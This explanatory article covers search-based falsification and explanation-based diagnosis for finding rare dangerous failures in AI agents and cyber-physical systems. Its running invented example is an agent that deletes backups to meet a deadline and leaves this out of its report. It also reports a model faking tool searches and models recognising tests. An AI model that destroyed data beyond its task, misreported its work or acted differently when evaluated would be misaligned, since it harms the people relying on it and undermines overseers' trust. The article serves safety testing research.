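# Search-based testing and explanation-based diagnosis of dangerous agent behavior

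## What the two approaches are asked to find

Search-based testing and explanation-based diagnosis are two ways of looking for dangerous behavior in an AI agent before the agent does harm. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by repeatedly taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or controlling a body, and observing the results. In search-based testing, testers put the agent in many situations, usually simulated, to find those where it goes wrong. In explanation-based diagnosis, they examine the agent's internal workings to learn what it would do and why.

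In an invented example, a company uses an agent built on a language model to maintain its servers. The agent handles almost every job well. But when a disk fills up halfway through a database migration and the ticket says the work must be done by morning, the agent sometimes deletes the company's backups to make room. It then finishes the migration and leaves the deletion out of its report.

A searcher who doesn't know that the agent sometimes deletes backups would build a mock company with fake servers and run the agent on thousands of maintenance jobs, varying the disk space, deadlines, permissions and ticket wording. After each run, a script checks whether any files are missing. If the agent came close to deleting files on a job, for example by opening the backup folder before finding space elsewhere, the searcher creates more jobs like that one. With luck, the agent eventually deletes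 the backups in one of the runs.

An explainer could start without a run in which the agent deletes the backups. The explainer records the model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes while processing an input, as the agent plans a migration on a nearly full disk. The explainer then perhaps breaks them down with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into a few recognizable features) and looks for signs that the model treats the backups as expendable. If the agent has already deleted the backups, the explainer can examine that run in the same way, then change something inside the model and check whether the agent still deletes them.

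### Failures, triggers, oracles and access

The deletion makes this run a *failure*, meaning a run in which the agent does something its tester has defined as unacceptable. A run can be a failure even if the agent completes its task, as it does here with the migration. The *trigger* is the condition in the input or environment under which the failure occurs, here a full disk together with a deadline.

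A trigger does not have to produce the failure every time. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same ticket can lead to a deletion on one run and a request for more disk space on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the same query and found that many queries, including some that the model refused on most attempts, had a small but nonzero chance of producing the harmful output.

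Testers use the word *oracle* for the rule, program or judge that decides whether a run counts as a failure. For the backups, a script that compares the files before and after each run might be enough, although somebody still has to list the files that matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives "a combination of tool calls that deleted important data" as an example of a failure. A program can easily detect that data was deleted, but it is harder to determine whether the data was important.

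For vaguer failures, testers often use another language model as the judge. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had a GPT-5 model grade conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior, with fixed instructions for each. Their misbehavior rates therefore measure how often the grader flagged something, and they acknowledge that the grader may be imperfect. Such a grader also counts only the kinds of misbehavior that someone has thought to describe. For example, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the team calls "calculator hacking". No grader had instructions to flag this behavior until someone described it.

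Testers also differ in what they can access. With *black-box* access they can use only the agent's inputs and outputs. With *white-box* access they can also use the model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) or its activations. As a rough guide, search is black-box work and explanation is white-box work, but there are exceptions on both sides. Yang and colleagues alter a model's weights to search for rare failures. A tester who removes the deadline from the ticket, reruns the job and finds the backups intact has learned something about the cause with only black-box access.

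### Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Suppose that a full disk and a deadline coincide in one job out of 50,000, and that the agent then deletes the backups half the time. The probability of failure per run, p, is 1 in 100,000. If the runs are independent and resemble the jobs the agent will get in real use, the chance that n runs in a row all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this chance to fall to 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. If p is 1 in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 runs.

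| Test runs | Failures expected | Chance that the tester sees none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |

Most safety tests fall near the top of this table. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the maintenance agent did a million jobs a day across all its customers, it would destroy about ten sets of backups daily. A developer who had tested it on 1,000 jobs would almost certainly not have seen it destroy any.

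By the same arithmetic, to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in N real jobs is below one, a tester needs about 3N test runs without a failure, three times as many runs as the deployment has jobs. Even a large simulation falls well short of that. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula, a simulation of that size would contain no such catastrophe about 90% of the time.

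Other fields met this problem earlier. In medicine, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications in n operations that the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND work, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is 3/p, where p is the death rate per mile. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, so one company has now covered roughly that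 distance, but only by putting the cars into service. Waymo's figure is the total distance driven, not a count of miles without a fatal crash.

Simulation costs less than test driving, but rare failures are still hard to find. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing and counted any fall as a catastrophic failure. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's whole training had used. Of 50 agents saved at different points in training, 36 never fell during random testing, so the testers had no basis for choosing among them.

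In the invented case, someone who already knew the trigger could fill the disk, set a deadline and see the agent delete the backups within two runs on average. Search-based testing and explanation-based diagnosis both aim to reduce the number of runs needed from 300,000 to about two.

### Finding, estimating and explaining

"Testing for" a dangerous behavior can mean any of three tasks. A method that is good at one can be useless for another.

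*Finding* a failure, which engineers call falsification, means producing at least one run that violates a stated safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a search for any sequence of disturbances **x** for which the resulting behavior f(**x**) violates the requirement ψ. ("Cyber-physical systems" are machines under software control, such as aircraft and cars.) One example is enough, because a safety requirement states that a certain bad event never happens. Even a contrived example counts as a violation, though how contrived it is will matter a good deal to a developer deciding what to fix.

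*Estimating* means working out how often failures occur, and a single example barely helps with that. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that automated red teaming, which uses software to provoke a model into misbehaving, shows where and how a model fails but not how probable failure is. An estimate has to cover every way of failing, including those the search missed. If the maintenance agent also deletes backups when its login is about to expire, a search that keeps returning full disks will undercount failures. Estimating therefore takes more testing than finding one failure. On the humanoid task, random testing by Uesato and colleagues took about 110,000 episodes on average to find one fall in the median case, and 510,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

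An estimate also depends on which situations are chosen. The same agent has a higher p at a company whose disks are always nearly full than at one with room to spare. Eshra and colleagues generated their test prompts with the help of a separate language model. Their estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts, and they warn against reading the numbers as rates in real use. Yang and colleagues hold a single prompt fixed and ask how often the model's own randomness leads to failure. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations with a new model. These failure rates are not interchangeable. When failures are too rare to count directly, researchers often use importance sampling, which means testing more often where failure is likely and then reweighting the results.

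*Explaining* a failure means saying why it happened. A complete log of the run in which the backups vanished shows the commands in order, but it doesn't show whether the deadline mattered or whether the agent would have treated customer records the same way. Corso and colleagues also list the task of finding the most likely failure, which is the failing scenario that is most probable in the real environment. Finding it helps set priorities, but it describes what happens without explaining why.

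### Three meanings of "explain"

"Why did the agent delete the backups?" can itself be three questions.

One question is which features of the situation bring on the behavior. For example, an agent might delete backups only when the disk is full and the ticket also has a deadline. Black-box testers can establish this by changing one condition at a time and rerunning the agent. This knowledge is enough to write a safeguard, such as a rule that blocks deletions during migrations, but it gives only weak grounds for predicting what the agent will do in untried situations.

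Another kind of finding is about the model's internal computation. Suppose the model deletes a backup folder because it mistakes the contents for temporary files. Or suppose it correctly represents the files as backups, but deletes them anyway because it predicts that asking for permission would make it miss the deadline. The trigger and the commands are the same in both cases, so a searcher could easily fail to distinguish them. But they call for different responses. The first agent needs better information about the file system, which the second would probably misuse.

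The remaining question is what in training caused the behavior. The developer may have rewarded the model for completed migrations in practice environments where nobody checked the backups. The most direct test is to train the model again without those environments and see whether the behavior still appears. Knowing the exact internal computation would not settle the question, because more than one kind of training might produce the same computation. Developers who want to keep the behavior out of the next model need this answer most, and it is often the most expensive to get.

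Much disagreement over whether a method "explains" failures comes from confusing two meanings of the word. Testing researchers tend to mean that the method identifies the conditions under which failures occur, while researchers who study the insides of models tend to mean that it identifies the computation that produces them.

### Who favors which approach

The search position is common among engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars, researchers in software testing, and red teams that attack AI models to expose their faults. They think an agent's behavior is what matters. A failing run is evidence that anyone can replay, and obtaining it doesn't require a correct theory of the model's internals. Corso and colleagues say black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. Engineers can formally verify some properties of a small neural network from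 its weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for that, so having the weights may not help. Some legal scholars take a similar view of regulation. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should rely on validation, meaning checks that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, because it is more practical and scales better than demanding explanations.

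Explanation-based diagnosis is favored mainly by interpretability researchers, who study what the computations inside neural networks represent, and by the alignment researchers who audit models for undisclosed goals or habits. They argue that no search can cover every situation a general-purpose agent will meet, and that a capable model may behave well because it recognizes a test. The second concern has some basis. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, and it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. This does not show that the model behaves differently during tests, but it would have to recognize them to do so. If a dangerous tendency leaves traces in the activations even while the model behaves well, researchers might detect it without finding the situation that triggers it.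 An explanation might also help a developer determine whether a fix removed the cause of a failure or only corrected the cases in the test set.

Few people hold either position exclusively. Corso, Moss and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the black-box survey, also co-wrote the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), which is largely about search and formal proof but also covers explainability and the monitoring of systems while they run. Interpretability researchers routinely check an explanation by changing the model's activations and running it again, which is a test of behavior. Researchers still disagree about where the next month of work should go, and about which evidence to believe when an agent passes every test but something in its activations looks wrong.

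## Falsification: searching a simulator for the case that fails

Engineers in aviation and driving developed most of the methods for finding rare failures. Their systems seldom failed in random tests but were hard to prove safe. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no run can violate a requirement, is hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often simplify the system or check only part of it. A simulator can run the actual software. Simulation generally can't prove that failures are absent, but engineers can replay and study any failure it finds.

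In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that detects an impending mid-air collision and tells the pilots to climb or descend. Search was the natural choice because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave them the prototypes as compiled programs with hidden internal state, which they could run in as many simulated encounters as their computing resources allowed. Reading the source code would not have been enough anyway, because a near collision develops over most of a minute as two aircraft, two pilots and two copies of the program react to one another, and the combination can fail even when each part works as designed.

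### Disturbances and the robustness score

The survey by Corso and colleagues describes the problem in terms of a system, an environment, disturbances and a requirement. Suppose the system is the software that drives a car toward a crosswalk. The environment includes the road, the car's body and a pedestrian. The disturbances are whatever the tester may vary, such as the pedestrian's acceleration or an error in the car's sensors. A simulator takes a sequence of disturbances **x** and returns a trajectory, the record of where everything was at each moment. The run is a failure if the trajectory violates the requirement.

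There are too many possible disturbance sequences to try them all. The crosswalk problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) has five disturbance values at each of 100 time steps, or 500 numbers per run. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ sequences. A tester therefore needs a way to tell which of two harmless runs came closer to a failure.

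Engineers get this from *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance is more than 2 m". Testers combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with time operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". To compute the robustness score of the resulting formula, they take the lowest value over the run for "always" and the highest for "eventually". They take the lower of two scores for "and", take the higher for "or", and reverse the sign for "not".

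The requirement "always stay more than 2 m from the pedestrian" therefore has the score

ρ = (smallest distance during the run) − 2

If the car never comes closer than 9 m, the score is 7. A score of 0.3 means that the car kept to the requirement with 30 cm to spare, and a negative score means that it violated the requirement. An invented search might go like this:

| Run | What the pedestrian does | Smallest distance | Score |
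|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosses well before the car arrives | 9.0 m | 7.0 |
| 40 | Sets off two seconds later | 5.5 m | 3.5 |
| 85 | Sets off later still and walks slowly | 3.2 m | 1.2 |
| 130 | Also slows down in the middle of the road | 2.3 m | 0.3 |
| 142 | Does the same while a sensor error makes her seem farther away | 1.4 m | −0.6 |

A tester who recorded only passes and failures would have seen four identical passes before the failure. The score showed that a later start and a slower walk were both worth pursuing.

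The score can also stay the same when the danger increases. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. By the rules above, the score at any moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the score is 2,500. If a disturbance cuts the vertical gap to 20 feet, the situation is more dangerous, but the score is still 2,500. Corso and colleagues list this as a known difficulty, in which quantities with large values mask the others. Testers can rescale the quantities if they know the ranges. They can also score each quantity separately and let an algorithm choose which one to lower next.

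### Minimizing the score

Once each **x** has a score, falsification is an optimization problem. The goal is to find the **x** with the lowest score, and the search stops when the score falls below zero. Simulated annealing is one of the simpler ways to do this. The algorithm makes a small random change to the current sequence and runs the simulator. If the score falls, it keeps the new sequence. If the score rises by an amount Δ, it keeps the new sequence anyway with probability exp(−βΔ). The tester can raise β during the search. For a rise of 0.5, the probability is 37% when β is 2 and less than 1% when β is 10.

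Accepting some worse runs helps because the lowest score among similar runs may still be positive. A search might find the most dangerous moment for a fast walker to set off, where any small change would raise the score. But the failure might occur only with a slow walker who sets off at a different time, and the search would then have to pass through safer runs to reach it.

Corso and colleagues sort the algorithms into four families, which differ in what they need from the simulator.

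| Family | How it finds failures | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | Alters whole sequences of disturbances to lower the score | Only a score for each run | The space of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run |
| Path planning | Grows a tree of partial runs toward unexplored or failing states | The environment's state, and a way to replay or restart a run partway | Poor at handling randomness that the tester doesn't control |
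| Reinforcement learning | Trains an adversary to choose each disturbance as the run unfolds | Usually the state at each step | Can need many runs, and the training can be brittle |
| Importance sampling | Draws disturbances from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights | A model of how likely each disturbance is | Has to find many failures to learn a good distribution |

Two free toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, have become the standard benchmarks for optimization-based falsification. In both, the user writes a requirement in temporal logic and the software searches for a run that violates it.

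### Adaptive stress testing: the most likely failure

A search that cares only about the score tends to return absurd failures. In almost any traffic simulation, an oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane too late for any driver to react. This violates "never collide" but says little about the driving software. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the failure that is most likely to happen. Their method looks for the disturbances that maximize

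p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

among runs that end in a failure. Here p(x | s) is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance x when the simulation is in state s. Engineers fit this model to data or write it from expert knowledge.

Reinforcement learning does the searching. An adversary chooses the disturbances, and after each run it receives a total reward with these parts:

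- for each step of the run, log p(x | s), which is lower the more unlikely the disturbance is;
- at the end, a large bonus if the run was a failure;
- at the end of a run without a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance, meaning how close the aircraft came to each other.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so an adversary that maximizes the first part looks for the most probable run. If the bonus is large enough, the adversary learns to cause a failure before it learns to cause a likely one.

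An adversary normally needs to see the state to choose its next move, but the state of ACAS X is hidden. Lee and colleagues had their adversary choose seeds for a random number generator. A seed fixes the generator's output, so the same list of seeds always reproduces the same encounter and can stand in for the state. The adversary searches a tree of seed lists, favoring seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new branch, it finishes the run with randomly chosen seeds and uses the result to update its reward estimates for the branches it passed through.

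They ran this search on 100 starting positions with two aircraft, simulating 2,000 encounters for each. The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the positions. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. The 18% is the search's success rate, and we can infer little from it about the danger to passengers. Other researchers ran another version of ACAS X through about six million simulated encounters. Roughly 1 in 5,700 ended in a near collision, a lower rate than with the system ACAS X was meant to replace.

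In one of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first alert but before the pilots began to respond, which the simulation assumed would take five seconds. One pilot then started to climb from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its advice, but the pilots' delay meant the reversal came too late. In other failures, a pilot spent the five seconds maneuvering against the instruction, which the researchers considered unusual. The likelihood model did not exclude such behavior, so people still had to sort the relevant failures from the rest. The team reported its results to the ACAS X developers while the system was still in development.

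Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems. They ran two simulators on the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old, and rewarded the adversary when only the new system failed. Developers who have just updated an agent will often want this comparison, because an ordinary search may keep returning faults that both versions share.

### Why a search settles on one failure

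A company that learns of one way its agent can delete backups will want to know about the others, but falsifiers are poor at finding them. Delecki and colleagues note that a search usually converges on one failure, perhaps the most likely or the worst, and leaves the rest unexplored.

A search can keep finding the same kind of failure because the optimizer looks for a single lowest point, and the robustness score doesn't reward a second failure for differing from the first. Once adaptive stress testing has found a failure, it uses the rest of the search to look for more probable versions of it. A tester can restart the search from a different point or penalize runs that resemble earlier ones, but then has to decide what counts as similar.

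Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tried to learn the whole distribution of failures instead. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure. If the tester knew v, they could choose each disturbance with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that follows. Runs generated this way always fail, and each failure turns up as often as it should relative to the others.

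Suppose another car has a 0.99 probability of keeping its speed, which leads to a crash with probability 0.001, and a 0.01 probability of accelerating, which leads to a crash with probability 0.1. Then v(s) is 0.00099 + 0.001, or about 0.002. Under the formula, the other car accelerates in about half of the runs instead of one in a hundred. Runs in which it keeps its speed and a crash still follows also appear, in proportion to their probability.

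v is hard to compute. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer computed it by working backward from crashes, which is feasible for two cars. They gave each car 900 possible states, so two cars have 810,000 joint states, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴, too many to do this directly. For five cars, they computed v for each pairing of the tested car with one other car, then trained a neural network to combine the results. Their approach found more failures than the methods they compared it with, for both two and five cars, although the driving policy they tested was a simple set of rules.

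### Importance sampling: from failures to a failure rate

The same idea of making failures common on purpose also gives an efficient way to estimate how often they happen. The tester draws disturbances from a *proposal distribution* q, under which failures are frequent, instead of from the real-world distribution p. Each failure then counts for less than one, in proportion to how much the tester exaggerated its chances:

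P̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(**x**ᵢ) · 1{run i fails}, with w(**x**) = p(**x**) / q(**x**)

The indicator 1{…} is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For the invented maintenance agent, a full disk and a deadline coincide in one job out of 50,000 in real use, and the agent then deletes the backups half the time. If a tester makes them coincide in half of all test jobs, which is 25,000 times as often as in real use, each deletion gets a weight of 1/25,000. In 1,000 test jobs, about 500 have the trigger and about 250 end in a deletion. The estimated deletion rate is 250 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the real rate.

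For the estimate to be right on average, q must give some chance to every situation in which the agent can fail. If the agent also deletes backups when its login is about to expire and q never includes an expiring login, running more test jobs will not correct the estimate. If q includes such logins but makes them much rarer than they are in reality, most sets of tests will miss them, but occasionally one will appear with a huge weight and make the estimate far too high. Large weights are therefore a sign that q is a poor choice.

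If each situation always has the same outcome, the best possible proposal is p restricted to the failures and rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. A single draw from it would give the exact failure rate. But rescaling requires knowing that rate, so testers can only approach this proposal in stages. In the *cross-entropy method*, they run a batch of tests, keep the share with the worst scores, fit q to those, and repeat until the worst runs are failures. *Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose a tenth of runs bring the car within 8 m of the pedestrian, a tenth of those runs bring it within 6 m, and so on through five levels. The probability of reaching the fifth level is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of 1 in 10.

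A proposal can also settle on one kind of failure, which makes the estimate of the failure probability wrong. Delecki and colleagues tested a controller that balances an upright pendulum, which can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimate was 54% too low on average, roughly the error expected from missing one of two equally likely failures. The estimate varied little between repetitions, so a tester who didn't know the true value could easily have trusted it.

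### Learning from weaker agents

Many of these methods need a score that falls gradually as a run gets closer to failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the tester learns only whether the agent failed. Their agents were small by current standards, but the result is still one of the clearest demonstrations of how much testing a targeted search can save.

They wanted to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts in situation x. A neural network could learn this from examples, but the humanoid agent fell too rarely to supply enough, so they used data from its earlier versions, which had fallen far more often. The training records already contained each starting position, the stage of training and whether the agent fell, so the predictor needed no new runs. To find a failure, they drew a random batch of starting positions, ran the agent from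 the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

They tried this on the humanoid and on an agent that drives a simulated car, where any collision with a wall was a failure. For the first two rows of the table, they evaluated five agents separately in each setting and took the median.

| Task | Random testing | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
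| Find one crash (driving) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Estimate the crash rate within a factor of 3 | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes |
| Estimate the fall rate within a factor of 3 | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes |

With the predictor, finding a fall took at most 56 episodes for each of the five humanoid agents. The predictor cut the search's computing time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. Replaying the starting positions that had made the humanoid fall during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one agent, replay found no falls because the agent had learned to handle those positions but was still unsafe in others.

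The savings are much smaller for estimating than for finding, 34-fold against about 3,100-fold on the humanoid. For the estimates, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling and worked out the best proposal when the same starting position sometimes leads to a failure and sometimes doesn't. The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)² f(x) / q(x) over all situations. Making this sum as small as possible, while the probabilities in q still add up to one, gives

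q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)

If two situations are equally common, but the agent always fails in the first and fails 1% of the time in the second, the tester should run the first situation ten times as often as the second, even though its failure rate is a hundred times higher. If every situation has a certain outcome, f is always 0 or 1, so the square root changes nothing and the formula gives the ideal proposal described above. The tester can sample from q by drawing a situation from p, keeping it with probability √f(x), and otherwise drawing again.

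An inaccurate predictor slows testing but does not bias the estimate, as long as it never predicts a zero chance of failure where the agent can fail. Only the relative sizes of its predictions matter much. If every prediction is ten times too high, the predictor still ranks the situations correctly, so the tester still runs the right ones. Data from weaker agents can therefore be useful for training the predictor, even though those agents fail far more often than the agent under test.

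The method assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues say it would be insufficient if the final agent's failures looked nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption is plausible for a humanoid, since a twisted starting pose that topples a weak agent is probably still difficult for a strong one. It is less plausible for an agent built on a language model, because some failures require competence. A weak model that never works out how to free disk space won't delete the backups to do it. Its records would contain many failed migrations but none with deleted backups, and a predictor trained on them could steer the tester away from the trigger.

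### Scaling up to traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) applied importance sampling to longer drives in dense traffic. In its simulator, the surrounding cars mostly behave like cars in recorded traffic data. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The importance weights then correct for hostile moves being more frequent than in real traffic.

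Training such a network is hard because the rare informative moments of driving get lost among the far more numerous uneventful ones. The team cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In one experiment, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress on that task.

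On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million short drives in normal traffic and once in 310 in the trained traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, the team needed 91,000 drives in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. They then tested a real car on two tracks, adding virtual traffic to what it perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million.

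In one failed attempt, they collected training data with the network's own current strategy. The network caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimates of the crash rate were too low. A tester who judged the search by the number of crashes it produced would have thought it was improving.

The study covers other vehicles and the shape of the road but leaves out weather and other factors. It also relies on a measure of how critical each moment is, based on whether a crash is possible within, for example, the next second. Physics makes this fairly easy to calculate for a car, but it is much less clear how to calculate it for a software agent halfway through a database migration.

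Delecki and colleagues later returned to the problem of missed failures. Like Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, they choose each disturbance according to the current state, but they do it with a trained neural network, so they don't have to divide the world into a finite list of states. During training, they score runs by how close they come to failure, instead of only as safe or failed, so that near misses also guide the network. They tested the method on the pendulum, the crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system and an F-16's ground-avoidance system, with true failure rates between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 samples, their average error was at most 6% in each case. On the pendulum, the method found falls in both directions.

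By 2026 researchers were also estimating how likely rare failures are in language models. Yang and colleagues alter a model's weights to bring out rare failures. This resembles using weaker agents, except that the researchers create the weaker model themselves. A believable p is harder to get for language models than for aircraft. Aviation engineers can fit theirs to radar data from the whole national airspace, whereas the estimates by Eshra and colleagues depended on which prompts they used. Without a good p, a tester can still find failures, but "the most likely failure" and "the failure rate" are only as meaningful as the guess used for p.

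### Does the requirement have to come first?

Critics often object that falsification finds only violations of requirements that somebody has already written down. Corso and colleagues partly agree in their survey, noting that in systems with machine-learned components, engineers may not fully understand the safety properties and subtle failures can go undetected.

But a requirement can describe an outcome without listing the ways to reach it. The rule about 500 and 100 feet covered two aircraft crossing in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, without anyone at the FAA having to imagine that case. Similarly, "no backup may disappear" covers a full disk, an expiring login and causes that nobody has thought of. People can often recognize catastrophic harm when they see it, so a fairly short list of forbidden outcomes may cover much of it.

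Corso and colleagues note that testers could also state the requirement in ordinary language instead of a formula, or rely on human preferences, both of which can express more than temporal logic. Engineers often prefer formulas because they are less ambiguous and computers can evaluate them efficiently. With a language model as the judge, a tester can now use a requirement like "the agent must not hide what it did". But a search for the runs with the worst grades will also find runs that the judge graded wrongly, so somebody has to check the failures it returns.

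The tester doesn't always need a numerical score. The method of Uesato and colleagues works with just a pass or fail, as does the one in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). Moss and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure across all the conditions under test and estimates its own uncertainty. They then test where the model is most uncertain, where it predicts the boundary between passes and failures, and where it predicts likely failures. They applied this to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. In 2023 they reported that the method was helping to supplement the FAA's certification process for the machine-learned parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The runway tests varied only two conditions,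 a far smaller space than an office full of software, and the method's computation grows with the cube of the number of tests.

Writing a good requirement usually takes more than one attempt. "Never collide" is too broad for a self-driving car because it counts crashes that no driver could avoid as failures. Some testers therefore penalize simulated drivers who break traffic laws, or count only collisions that are the tested car's fault. A requirement can also be too narrow. If the script for the maintenance agent checks only that the backup files still exist, an agent that overwrites them with empty files will pass. A tester who reads the passing runs might notice the empty files, add a check on the contents, and apply it to all the recorded runs.

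The objection is strongest for behavior that nobody would think to forbid, such as GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking." Until someone described that behavior, a falsifier could have produced thousands of runs containing it without flagging any as a failure.

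## Adversarial environments and automated auditors

A falsifier changes what happens inside an existing simulator. It can vary a pedestrian's walking speed, for example, but the road and the crosswalk stay the same. That is too little variation for testing an agent that will maintain servers for many companies, each with its own tools, rules and habits. Researchers test such agents by having a program generate whole environments and searching for the ones in which the agent fails.

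A program with that much freedom can easily produce failures that are nobody's fault, because it can make every task impossible.

### Regret: failures that another agent avoids

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must find a goal on a grid while seeing only nearby squares. Another neural network, the adversary, designs the grid by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. If the adversary is rewarded only for how badly the agent does, it can get the maximum reward by walling off the goal. Placing obstacles at random avoids this but almost never produces a real maze.

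Their method, PAIRED, brings in a second agent that attempts the same grid. The adversary's reward is the *regret*:

regret(θ) = U(second agent, θ) − U(agent under test, θ)

Here θ is the design of the environment and U is the reward an agent collects in it. Strictly, regret is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in that environment. Nobody knows the best possible reward, so the second agent's reward stands in for it. With invented rewards, four grids might compare like this:

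| Grid | Agent under test | Second agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long maze | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent under test receives no reward in the last three grids, so an adversary rewarded only for that agent's failure would receive the same reward for each. If the adversary is rewarded for regret instead, it receives nothing for the walled-off goal, because the second agent can't reach that goal either. It receives more for the short maze than for the long one, because agents are rewarded more for finishing quickly. The adversary's reward is therefore highest for the easiest environment that the second agent solves and the tested agent doesn't. This also helps developers, because a short failing case is easier to study than a long one.

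Dennis and colleagues used regret to train agents. All three networks learned together, so the adversary had to design harder grids as the agent improved. They then tested the agents on layouts designed by a person. In a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with the purely hostile adversary and none for those trained on random grids. In a harder maze, the PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did.

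To use regret for testing, a tester would freeze the agent and let only the adversary and the second agent learn. U has to include the harm. If it counts only completed migrations, a maintenance agent that deletes the backups and finishes on time gets the maximum score, and the regret is zero. The regret is also zero wherever both agents fail in the same way. If the second agent learned in the same practice environments, where nobody checked the backups, it may well delete them too, so a second agent with a different training history would make a better comparison.

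### Searching for different failures

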